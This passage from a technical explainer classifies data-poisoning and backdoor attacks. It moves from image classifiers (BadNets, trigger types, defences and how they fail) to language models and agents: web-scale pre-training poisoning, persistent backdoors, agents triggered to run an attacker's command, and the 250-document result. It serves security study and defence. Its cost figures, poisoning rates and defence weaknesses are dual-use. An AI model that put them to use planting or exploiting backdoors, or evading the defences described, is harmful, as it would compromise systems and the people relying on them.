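| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The network with the bomb trigger lost 12 points of accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, a drop that is hard to see in the overall figures but that a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

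Partial retraining didn't remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, it correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered ones. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, correctly classified 70.2% of triggered signs.

In the BadNets paper, the attacker is the company that trains the network, and in some runs the researchers had to adjust the training settings to make the attack work. Supplying a doctored model is model poisoning, but "backdoor poisoning" fits when an outsider plants the same kind of poisoned samples in someone else's training set. Zhao and colleagues cite another attack from 2017 that needed only a few poisoned samples and no access to the model. Since "BadNets" can refer to either situation, anyone who uses the name in an incident report should also say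 who trained the model.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy and attack success rate don't mean much separately. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate for backdoors as the number of times the backdoor activates divided by the number of triggered inputs.

An invented example shows why. A company tests its spam filter on 600 legitimate emails and 400 spam emails. Before the attack, the filter classifies 980 of them correctly, and afterwards 977, so clean accuracy has fallen from 98% to 97.7%. The testers then add the trigger phrase to the 400 spam emails, and 372 reach the inbox:

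372 ÷ 400 = 93%

The testers should leave the legitimate emails out of this calculation. If they added the phrase to those as well and all 600 reached the inbox, the rate would appear to be 972 ÷ 1,000, or 97.2%, although the backdoor had no effect on the legitimate emails. They should also try the triggered spam on a filter trained on trusted data. If 8 of the 400 get past that filter too, the backdoor accounts for about 91 of the 93 percentage points. The yellow square in the traffic-sign experiment caused some mistakes even without a backdoor, since the honestly trained network's accuracy was 82% on signs with the square and 90% on signs without it.

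If the company installs a defence that makes the filter mark every email as spam, the attack success rate falls to zero, but clean accuracy falls to 40%. Without a clean accuracy figure, a low attack success rate may just mean that the defence made the filter useless. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Among those at AI conferences, about 65% reported the attack success rate and about 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%.

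### Kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | Puts the same small pattern on each input | A yellow square on a traffic sign |
| Blended | Mixes a pattern into the whole input | A faint second image over a photograph |
| Input-dependent | Generates a different pattern or position for each input | A trigger made by a second neural network |
| Physical object | Places a real object where a camera will see it | Earrings worn in front of a face recognition system |
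| Semantic | Changes a meaningful detail but not what the input shows | A different expression on the same person's face |

A blended trigger replaces each pixel with a weighted average. If the pattern has a weight of 10%, an original pixel value of 200 and a pattern value of 50 give

0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185

Cinà and colleagues count blending and slight image warping among "functional" triggers. In text, a trigger can be a character, a word or a whole sentence.

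The categories overlap. Cinà and colleagues call sunglasses a semantic trigger, while Vassilev and colleagues describe them as a physical object. Both are right, because "semantic" describes the change in the picture and "physical" describes how the attacker made it. The term "dynamic" is less clear. Abad and colleagues use it for triggers that differ from input to input. Zhao and colleagues define a dynamic attack as one that evolves over time, but give input-dependent triggers as examples.

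Some triggers work only on inputs from a particular class. A sticker might affect stop signs but not warning signs, so an investigator who tries a suspected trigger on only one class could miss the backdoor.

### Altered labels and clean labels

In the BadNets experiments, the attacker changed the labels, so anyone who looked at the poisoned samples would have seen stop signs labelled as speed limits. A clean-label backdoor attack keeps the labels correct by adding the trigger only to samples that already belong to the attacker's target class.

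Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, and the word-weight filter suggests why. If the attacker adds "zephyr" to ordinary newsletters that the filter already scores as legitimate, the loss on them is low from the start, so training is unlikely to give "zephyr" a large negative weight. The attacker may have to alter the newsletters so that their usual words are less informative, which takes more work and more knowledge of the model.

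The size of the class also limits how much data the attack can poison. In a dataset with 100 equal classes, poisoning every image in one class affects only 1% of the data. With 1,000 classes, the maximum is 0.1%. Because of this limit, Abad and colleagues couldn't test Narcissus, a clean-label attack, at the poisoning rates they had used for attacks that change labels.

### Do backdoors need their own family?

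Most backdoor attacks involve control of both training and test data, but this is a poor way to define them. Vassilev and colleagues say backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require both, but they also say an attacker can plant a backdoor through the source code, without touching the training data. At test time, an attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign controls the sign but not the camera's image file, and if ordinary users supply the trigger themselves, the attacker doesn't need to do anything.

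A backdoor attacker chooses a pattern rather than particular inputs, although some surveys treat backdoors as a kind of targeted attack. Zhao and colleagues make this distinction when they sort attacks by scope, with "single-instance" attacks on one sample and "single-pattern" attacks on every input that shares a feature. Treating backdoors as targeted is also awkward if "targeted" refers to the output, because a backdoor can be untargeted in that sense. In one of the traffic-sign experiments, the attacker used a backdoor to cause any wrong answer whenever the yellow square appeared, and Gu and colleagues call that an untargeted attack.

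The practical reasons for treating backdoors as a separate family are stronger than the argument about control. An attacker can keep using a backdoor until someone removes it or blocks the trigger, and defenders can use methods that make sense only if there is a trigger, such as reconstructing it from the model. An organisation whose forms offer only "targeted" and "untargeted" should write "backdoor" and describe the trigger in the free-text field.

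### Triggers that nobody planted

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no method can tell a backdoor trigger from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the data or the attack. The paper supports this with examples, not a formal proof.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. But a photo collection might contain cats in hats anyway, and there is no obvious reason for a detector to flag the hats rather than some other unusual detail. In another experiment, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that antlers have a similar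 effect on CIFAR-10 models, which tend to classify pictures containing them as "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data contain natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor.

A working trigger does not prove that a model was poisoned. If the trigger works just as well on a model trained on trusted data, the attack is probably evasion.

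Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when k training examples contain it, where a higher output means the model favours the example's label more strongly. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If adding one more triggered image to the training data raises a model's output by 0.3, and adding one more image with grass in it raises the output by 0.01, the trigger is 30 times as strong as the grass. Researchers estimated these effects for a red square in 1% of CIFAR-10's training images by training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detection algorithm uses an approximation that needs less computation, and removes the examples that contain the strongest feature.

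They reason that a natural feature stronger than the attacker's trigger would make a better backdoor, so defenders have no reason to look for the trigger. This is a good point about detection in principle, but an attacker may be satisfied with a trigger that works half the time. The method could also discard useful data, such as photographs of a rare dog breed. The paper uses this breed as its example of a strong natural feature, because a few extra photographs of it improve accuracy quickly.

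### Looking for unusual samples

Each defence below depends on an assumption, and an attacker who knows it can try to violate it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) sorts attacks and defences under the same headings, including trigger type and labelling strategy, so readers can more easily see which attacks a defence might stop and which have no defence.

In activation clustering, the defender trains a model on the suspect data and compares the features it computes for samples that share a label. If the speed-limit class contains poisoned stop signs, the model identifies those by their sticker and the genuine speed-limit signs by their number, so the two groups' features should form separate clusters. The defender then removes the suspicious cluster. Spectral signatures, a related method, finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and removes the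 samples furthest from the average along it.

Both methods assume that poisoned and genuine samples have different features. Spectral signatures also needs that difference to be the main source of variation. Suppose genuine speed-limit signs vary in brightness, with a variance of 4, and poisoned ones differ from them by 10 on some other feature. If a share p of the class is poisoned and the groups don't otherwise vary on that feature, its variance is

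100 × p × (1 − p)

When 20% of the samples are poisoned, the variance between the poisoned and clean groups is 16, so the method uses the direction that separates them and finds the poisoned samples. At 2%, this variance is only 1.96, so the method uses brightness instead and misses them. At 50%, the average lies halfway between the two groups, so neither stands out.

The share p is measured within the class, not across the whole training set. In a dataset with 100 equal classes, an attacker who poisons 1% of the images and gives them all the same label supplies about half of that class. A low overall poisoning rate can therefore be very high within the class that the defence examines.

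Vassilev and colleagues report that activation clustering and spectral signatures failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Khaddaj and colleagues cite attacks that also defeat this kind of defence because they are designed to give poisoned samples the same features as clean ones.

### Reconstructing the trigger or inspecting the model

Neural Cleanse, the first method of trigger reconstruction, works on a trained model. For each class, it searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign inputs from other classes to that class. If the smallest pattern found changes at least 60 pixels for nine of ten classes but only 4 for the tenth, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor. The defender can then try to remove the backdoor by pruning (cutting out parts of the network) or by retraining. Retraining only the last layers may not be enough, as the experiment with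 Swedish traffic signs shows.

This approach assumes that the trigger is small and in a fixed position, which isn't true of a hat or an input-dependent pattern. The method could also raise a false alarm about a clean model if a natural trigger fits that description.

Model inspection looks for signs of a backdoor in the network as a whole. One system, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, trains a classifier to tell clean models from models with backdoors. It works on images, speech, text and tabular data, but the defender first has to train thousands of example models. Vassilev and colleagues write that inspection methods generally assume fixed trigger patterns, so they are likely to work less well on newer triggers. Inspection also has a theoretical limit when the attacker runs the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that leave a model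 looking exactly like an honestly trained one and that only someone with a secret key can use.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that an attacker can't change a given prediction by poisoning fewer than a certain number of samples. One such defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, takes a majority vote among separately trained models, as described earlier for untargeted attacks.

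Suppose 50,000 images are split into 50 groups and one model is trained on each. If 36 models classify a test image as "stop" and 14 as "speed limit", ten added images could at worst change the vote to 26 against 24, so "stop" would still win, whatever trigger they contained.

However, ten images are only 0.02% of the data, and an attack that poisons 1% of it would use about 500. More groups would raise the limit, but each model would then learn from fewer images. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, the underlying assumption is that a model can do well using only features that appear in many examples. If the dataset contains 20 photographs of a rare dog breed, at least 30 of the 50 models will be trained without any of them.

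A certified answer can also be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the poisoned samples didn't change it. If models trained on clean data would misread a stop sign with a sticker on it, the certified answer will be wrong too.

### How the defences compare

Most papers test a new defence in conditions that suit it. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. They therefore ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four network designs and three image datasets. The table shows some of their average results at a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

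| Defence | Stage | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Before training | 47.5% | 12.2% |
| Spectral signatures | During training | 79.6% | 55.0% |
| PDB | During training | 22.0% | 62.2% |
| NAD | After training | 20.5% | 61.8% |
| AIBD | After training | 17.4% | 2.8% |
| BadExpert | After training | 87.9% | 82.2% |

AIBD has the lowest attack success rate in the table, but only because the model hardly works any more. BadExpert preserves accuracy but leaves the backdoor in place. PDB and NAD offer the best compromise, though about one triggered image in five still has the effect the attacker wanted. The poor result for spectral signatures may partly reflect the size of the classes. At this poisoning rate, an attacker who changes labels can supply about five-sixths of the images in the chosen class, which makes the genuine ones look unusual.

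The ranking changed completely on ImageNet. Metasift cut the attack success rate to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. Every other defence either left the backdoor working or ruined the model, except PDB, which didn't finish within ten hours.

Simple attacks sometimes succeeded too. In the newer tests on CIFAR-100, BadNets succeeded 93.8% of the time against incompatibility clustering, a defence that assumes poisoned samples don't help a model classify clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues had described this defence's results as state of the art. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors generally recognised models with BadNets backdoors but missed successful clean-label Narcissus attacks.

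Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. They also tested only on images and didn't include activation clustering or certified defences based on partitioning. Default settings are still a reasonable test for a defender who doesn't know what the attack looks like and so can't adjust them accordingly.

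Running a defence on a clean model can also lower its accuracy. With no poisoned data, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 82.4% with BadExpert but only 39.6% with I-BAU, another defence that works on finished models. When the researchers repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences, so a single successful clean-up is weak evidence that the backdoor has gone.

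## Classifying attacks on large language models

Researchers developed BadNets and many of the defences against it for labelled images. A large language model learns mostly from unlabelled text and generates text, so its output has no exact equivalent of "the wrong class". It also learns in several stages, using data from different people.

### Who could alter the data

The model is first pre-trained on tokens (words or pieces of words). It is then trained on examples of answered requests, a stage called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. Next, preference training uses people's choices between two answers to the same request. A company may then fine-tune the model again for its own purposes.

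| Stage | Data | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Text from the web, books and code | Anyone who can publish or edit a web page |
| Instruction tuning | Requests with model answers | Contractors and contributors to shared datasets |
| Preference training | Choices between two answers | Paid raters, or users if the developer learns from their ratings |
| Later fine-tuning | A company's own examples or a downloaded dataset | Staff, suppliers and whoever published the dataset |

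The training stage at which data is poisoned narrows down who could have done it, but doesn't determine which family the attack belongs to. For example, a rater who always picks the answer that praises a certain airline biases the model toward that airline, which is closest to a targeted attack. If the rater does this only when the request contains an odd phrase, it is a backdoor attack. A rater who deliberately picks the worse answer every time is carrying out an untargeted attack.

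### Getting text into pre-training data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied two ways an outsider could tamper with ten popular datasets. In a split-view attack, someone takes over a web address listed in a dataset and changes what the next developer downloads from it. In a frontrunning attack, someone edits a site such as Wikipedia shortly before it publishes a copy of itself, and the edit stays in that copy even if a moderator soon reverses it on the site.

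*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports that a split-view attack could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its some 400 million captioned images, for about $60. This figure is for one image dataset, so it is weak evidence of what it would cost to poison a language model's text. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind at the time.

They also added integrity checks to the most popular tool for downloading such datasets. The checks reject any altered file, even an image that its owner has only resized. The researchers proposed countering frontrunning by copying pages in random order or by delaying new edits until moderators have had time to reverse them.

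Wikipedia may also be a less useful way in than it was. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the English edition. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset behind OLMo, an open language model, so an attacker could have reached nearly 0.3% of that dataset. In Dolma 3, a newer dataset from the same project, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents. (The comparison is rough, because a share of documents isn't a share of tokens and developers often give Wikipedia extra weight.)

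Most of the newer dataset comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how often a comment posted on someone else's page would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. When they replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and about 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality:

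0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. The estimate assumes that the attacker can post on every page with comments, so it is probably too high for sites whose moderators delete spam. Planted advertisements failed completely because their text didn't appear in the plain-text version of the page.

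### Does the poison survive later training?

Training a chatbot on carefully chosen examples after pre-training could undo the attacker's work. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this on models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They pre-trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then applied clean instruction tuning and preference training.

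| Attack | Trigger | Result after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the private text in the prompt | Yes | Persisted, and in all but the smallest model worked better than a hand-written request for the text |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Prefer one product, or state a false fact | No | Persisted |

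The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Even in the failed attack, the trigger often made the model's answers incoherent. An incident report on such a model should record the attacker's goal separately from the effect, since an investigator who saw only the incoherent answers would probably guess the wrong goal.

Zhang and colleagues use "persisted" for any measurable difference from a clean model. They trained on only about 5% of the full OLMo dataset, and their models may have been too weak to learn the more complicated behaviour.

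Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the result to agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would run the attacker's program. One trigger was a company name that could easily occur in file paths on the victim's machine. With that trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion, on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to insert, the largest model issued the command on only 10.5% of prompts.

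These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the reported rate would be

1 − 0.95³² = 81%

That is a fair way to measure the danger from an agent that many people use all day, but it is not comparable to a success rate for single attempts.

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, whereas Graf and colleagues found that clean instruction tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. In their tests of planted brand preferences, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in one with 709 million. The difference may lie in the planted behaviour, since ordinary training examples might well contradict a preference between two brands but never contain a rare trigger.

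### Where the three families fit badly

The attack that made models prefer one product had no trigger. It is better classified as targeted, in the same sense as an attack on a subpopulation, because it affected only certain comparisons that the attacker chose in advance, such as one brand of printer against another. Zhang and colleagues describe it as changing the model "globally", although by this they mean for every user.

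This classification still fits only loosely. An attack on an image classifier targets one picture or a group of similar pictures, but people can bring up printers in countless ways, many of which the attacker never thought of. There may also be no correct answer. A claim that California is larger than Texas is wrong, but a recommendation for a certain printer may only be biased, and an investigator can show the bias only by comparing the model with one trained on trusted data. Fendley and colleagues would treat a topic like this as a trigger, so a record of the attack should name the topic, whichever family it lists.

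Medical misinformation is a harder case because the topic can be very broad. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), from the US government's AHRQ PSNet, summarizes a *Nature Medicine* experiment in which Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%.

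The 4.8% could be a relative increase or a number of percentage points, which is worth checking before repeating the figure. If 20% of a clean model's answers were harmful, a relative increase would bring the poisoned model to about 21%, while an increase in percentage points would bring it to 24.8%. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the harmful answers came in response to adversarial prompts, so the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary patient would get one. Scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change.

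An attack on vaccine advice is targeted, since the attacker chose the subject. If someone planted errors across medical topics to make a medical chatbot useless, "untargeted" would be closer, because the damage would cover nearly everything the chatbot is for. But the same model could also be used to write code, which the attack would not affect. Whether the attack is targeted or untargeted therefore depends on which uses the investigator considers, and the record should state them.

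Model poisoning, which changes a model's weights directly rather than its training data, can produce the same false answers. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted incorrect biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. Searching the training data for false articles would not detect this attack.

Attacks on privacy are also hard to classify. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), researchers added samples to a small model's training data to make the model more likely to reveal one person's social security number, which appeared elsewhere in the data. The attack is targeted, but the attacker wants an accurate output, so a definition that requires a wrong answer would exclude it.

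| Effect on the model | Family | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Writes worse text in general | Untargeted | How much performance fell, and on what |
| States a false fact or favours a brand | Targeted | The topic, and how a clean model answers |
| Gives bad advice across a whole field | Targeted if the attacker singled out the field | Whether other subjects are affected |
| Reveals a secret from its training data | Targeted | That the aim was to violate privacy |
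| Repeats private text after a trigger | Backdoor | That the aim was to violate privacy |
| Produces gibberish after a trigger | Backdoor | That the aim was to deny service |
| Issues a harmful command when it meets an ordinary file path | Backdoor | That the attacker doesn't have to supply the trigger |

The gibberish attack is a backdoor attack, because the attacker aims to make the model unavailable only when the trigger is present. Researchers call it "denial of service", so readers may mistake it for an untargeted or availability attack.

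### Instruction data

Instruction datasets are much smaller, and developers often check them by hand, so an outsider has less chance of altering them. The more likely attackers are people who already write or supply the examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who provide such data, but add that the practicality of this is less well studied than that of poisoning web pages.

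According to Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues showed in 2023 that just 100 poisoned instruction samples could make the language model T5 treat phrases of the attacker's choice as negative. This is a backdoor attack if the attacker has to insert the phrase, but closer to a targeted attack if users write it anyway, as with Joe Biden's name in the earlier example.

Some attacks aim at a whole task, such as summarising or translating. *PoisonForge* (2026) is a benchmark of such attacks, in which poisoning 1% of the instruction data makes the model include the attacker's keywords in its answers. The 12 open models tested, which had between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, kept their general abilities. These attacks are targeted because the attacker chose the task and nobody has to alter the request. A company that uses a model only for that task might reasonably object to this label,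 since every answer it gets is affected.

The researchers trained for up to six passes through the data so that the poison could take full effect. A developer who makes only one pass may see a weaker effect.

### Preference data

Preference data has labels in a sense, because each choice marks one answer as better. One common method trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model scores two answers r₁ and r₂, it estimates the probability that a person prefers the first as

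1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Scores of 2 and 0 give the first answer about an 88% probability of being chosen. If the rater chose the first answer, the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If a dishonest rater chose the second, the loss is about 2.13, and training will bring the scores closer together or reverse them. Swapping a choice is therefore label flipping, even though the text of both answers stays the same.

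Souly and colleagues cite an attack by Rando and Tramèr that poisoned the data for a reward model to plant a universal backdoor, intended to make the chatbot comply with any harmful request that contained the trigger. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the choices themselves, without a separate reward model, but Fu and colleagues found in a 2024 benchmark that attacks during this kind of training are feasible too.

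Deliberate slant is particularly hard to prove in raters' feedback because raters also have honest preferences. A rater who likes short answers or dislikes a politician may influence the model without meaning to attack it. As with other kinds of poisoning, the bias must be intentional to count, so a consistent bias in one rater's choices is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish poisoning.

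### Later fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a finished model may use its own records, a dataset from the web or answers generated by another model. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers poisoned examples that teach a model to reason step by step. The attack succeeded over 80% of the time when 2% of the examples were poisoned, and scores on ordinary benchmarks held up.

Further training on clean data did little to remove the effects of the poisoning. The attack's success rate fell from 81% to 80% in one test after fine-tuning on clean examples, and from 60% to 56% in another after DPO. A company's own fine-tuning may therefore not remove poisoning from a model it downloaded. If the supplier deliberately poisoned that model, the attack counts as model poisoning.

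### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, from institutions including the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. Developers train larger models on more text, so under that assumption attacking a larger model would be harder because it would take far more poisoned documents.

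The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the training data to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

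The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text (roughly, how unpredictable it is) with and without the trigger. They considered the text noticeably damaged if perplexity rose by more than 50. The attack didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by over 200 for every size of model.

In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of poisoned samples, the attack succeeded about as often at every rate. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

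In a third experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. But the added examples were harmless requests. The number of examples of refusing a harmful request without the trigger always matched the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment doesn't show what a much larger set of refusals would do.

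### A fixed number or a fixed share?

The documents in the first experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The table compares this fixed number with the fixed share of 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used. The last corpus is larger than any used for training in these experiments and is included only to show the scale.

| Training corpus | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
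|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 0.0000042% | About 6 million |

Poisoning the largest model took no more than 250 documents, which is strong evidence that this attack does not require a fixed share of the training data. If it did, and 250 documents were only just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400.

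However, the largest model had more parameters as well as more data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution. The runs with half and double the usual text help to separate the two effects because they vary the amount of data at a fixed model size, but they cover only a fourfold range. The fine-tuning experiment covers a hundredfold range with a single model.

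*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* overgeneralises the result by presenting it as a rule that the number of poisoned samples matters and the rate doesn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the 250-document attack only produced gibberish, in models much smaller than today's leading ones, and doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues concede most of this. They tested three backdoor behaviours: producing gibberish, switching language and, in fine-tuning only, complying with harmful requests. They didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive later training stages.

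Later experiments suggest that harder behaviours need more poisoned data. When Hu and colleagues reduced their poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The poison contained ten times as many documents as had reliably produced gibberish, but only slightly more tokens, about 500,000 compared with 420,000. The comparison isn't exact, since the agents had also gone through clean training, and the result comes from a single run.

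The experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus was responsible. Hu and colleagues kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens, so cutting the number by a factor of 200 also cut the share by the same factor. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues have the same problem. To tell which was responsible, researchers have to hold one constant while changing the other.

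Graf and colleagues ran a similar experiment on brand preferences, although it wasn't their main purpose. They kept the share of poisoned tokens constant and trained larger models on more text, so the largest model saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. Before instruction tuning, the effect was roughly the same across model sizes. This could be because the share mattered or because the effect had already reached its ceiling.

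For general damage, the share clearly matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted text worsens a model's predictions on clean text. They write ε for the poisoning rate and Δ for the relative rise in perplexity, and find that approximately

Δ = C × εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a is 1.5, doubling the poisoning rate multiplies the damage by about 2.8. Under standard smoothness assumptions a should be 2 for small rates, but in their experiments it wasn't a whole number. They offer an explanation based on rare examples that carry a lot of information, and they treat its application to language models as a hypothesis.

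If a is 1 and C stays the same, moving 420,000 tokens of junk from the 12-billion-token corpus to the 260-billion-token one would reduce the general damage to about 1/22 of what it was. Clean examples contain plenty of grammar and facts, which counteract the junk. A backdoor can escape this dilution because clean examples hardly ever contain its trigger, as with "zephyr" in the spam filter.

Using more poisoned samples doesn't always help the attacker either. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, using five or ten times the best number of samples made the model less likely to reveal the secret. A report on a poisoned language model should therefore give the poisoned documents' total length in tokens and the behaviour they were meant to teach, as well as the counts recommended for image attacks.

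### Which defences hold

Filtering removes some poisoned text before training, but it is difficult when an attack needs only a small number of documents to succeed. If an attacker plants 5,000 documents and a filter catches 95% of them, 250 remain. In a corpus of 100 million documents, a filter that wrongly rejects 1% of genuine text would also discard about a million good documents to catch those 4,750 poisoned ones.

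Filters work best on text that looks strange. Zhang and colleagues think a perplexity filter might catch gibberish, but they expect planted beliefs and requests to repeat a prompt to pass most filters because these read like normal English. Some developers rewrite web text with a model before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports poisoning that survives defences applied to the data.

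The choice of loss during instruction tuning may help defend against poisoning. Developers often calculate the loss only on the answer, but *PoisonForge* found that calculating it on the request as well made attacks substantially less successful. This change is easy to try, though the result comes from one benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers measure their own exposure by planting harmless backdoors at several poisoning rates and checking which ones remain in the finished model. This would provide evidence from models far larger than outside researchers can afford to train.

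Benchmarks aren't enough to detect poisoning after training, since the poisoned models in most of these experiments scored about as well as clean ones. Alber and colleagues instead checked medical answers against a knowledge graph, a structured database of established facts. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The method relies on agreed facts, so it would be of little use against poisoning that biases a model towards a brand or a politician.

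For agents, Hu and colleagues favour controls on what the agent can do. An agent has to issue a command before it can cause harm, whatever the trigger, so the operator can restrict its permissions, screen its commands or ask a person to approve risky ones. These controls also work when the harmful instruction came from a planted document instead of the training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a clinical review, describes this kind of prompt injection as often the more pressing risk in tools already in use.

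## Assigning NIST identifiers

The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy (NIST AI 100-2e2025) has an index that gives each class of attack an identifier. Targeted poisoning, for example, is NISTAML.024. In his slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) says the index allows more precise references to attacks and should help companies build compliance-checking software.

The names in the index can be misleading. Someone who finds a backdoor in an image classifier and looks up "data poisoning" will get NISTAML.013, which for that kind of system means an attack on availability. It is safer to establish the facts of the case first and use them to choose the identifier.

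### The five dimensions

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

The type of AI comes first because NIST has one taxonomy for predictive AI, which classifies or predicts, and another for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Vassilev and colleagues note that a generative model can also do predictive work, such as judging whether a review is positive. It makes sense to code an attack on a model used this way as predictive, because the attacker is trying to change a label.

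The attack stage is either training or deployment. Data poisoning is a training-stage attack, even if the victim does not notice it until months after deployment. The attacker's goal is to violate availability, integrity or privacy. A fourth goal, enabling misuse, applies only to generative AI.

The capabilities differ between the two types of system.

| Capability | What it means | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
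|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker can insert or modify training samples | Yes | Yes |
| Model control | The attacker can change the model's parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Query access | The attacker can send inputs and see the outputs | Yes | Yes |
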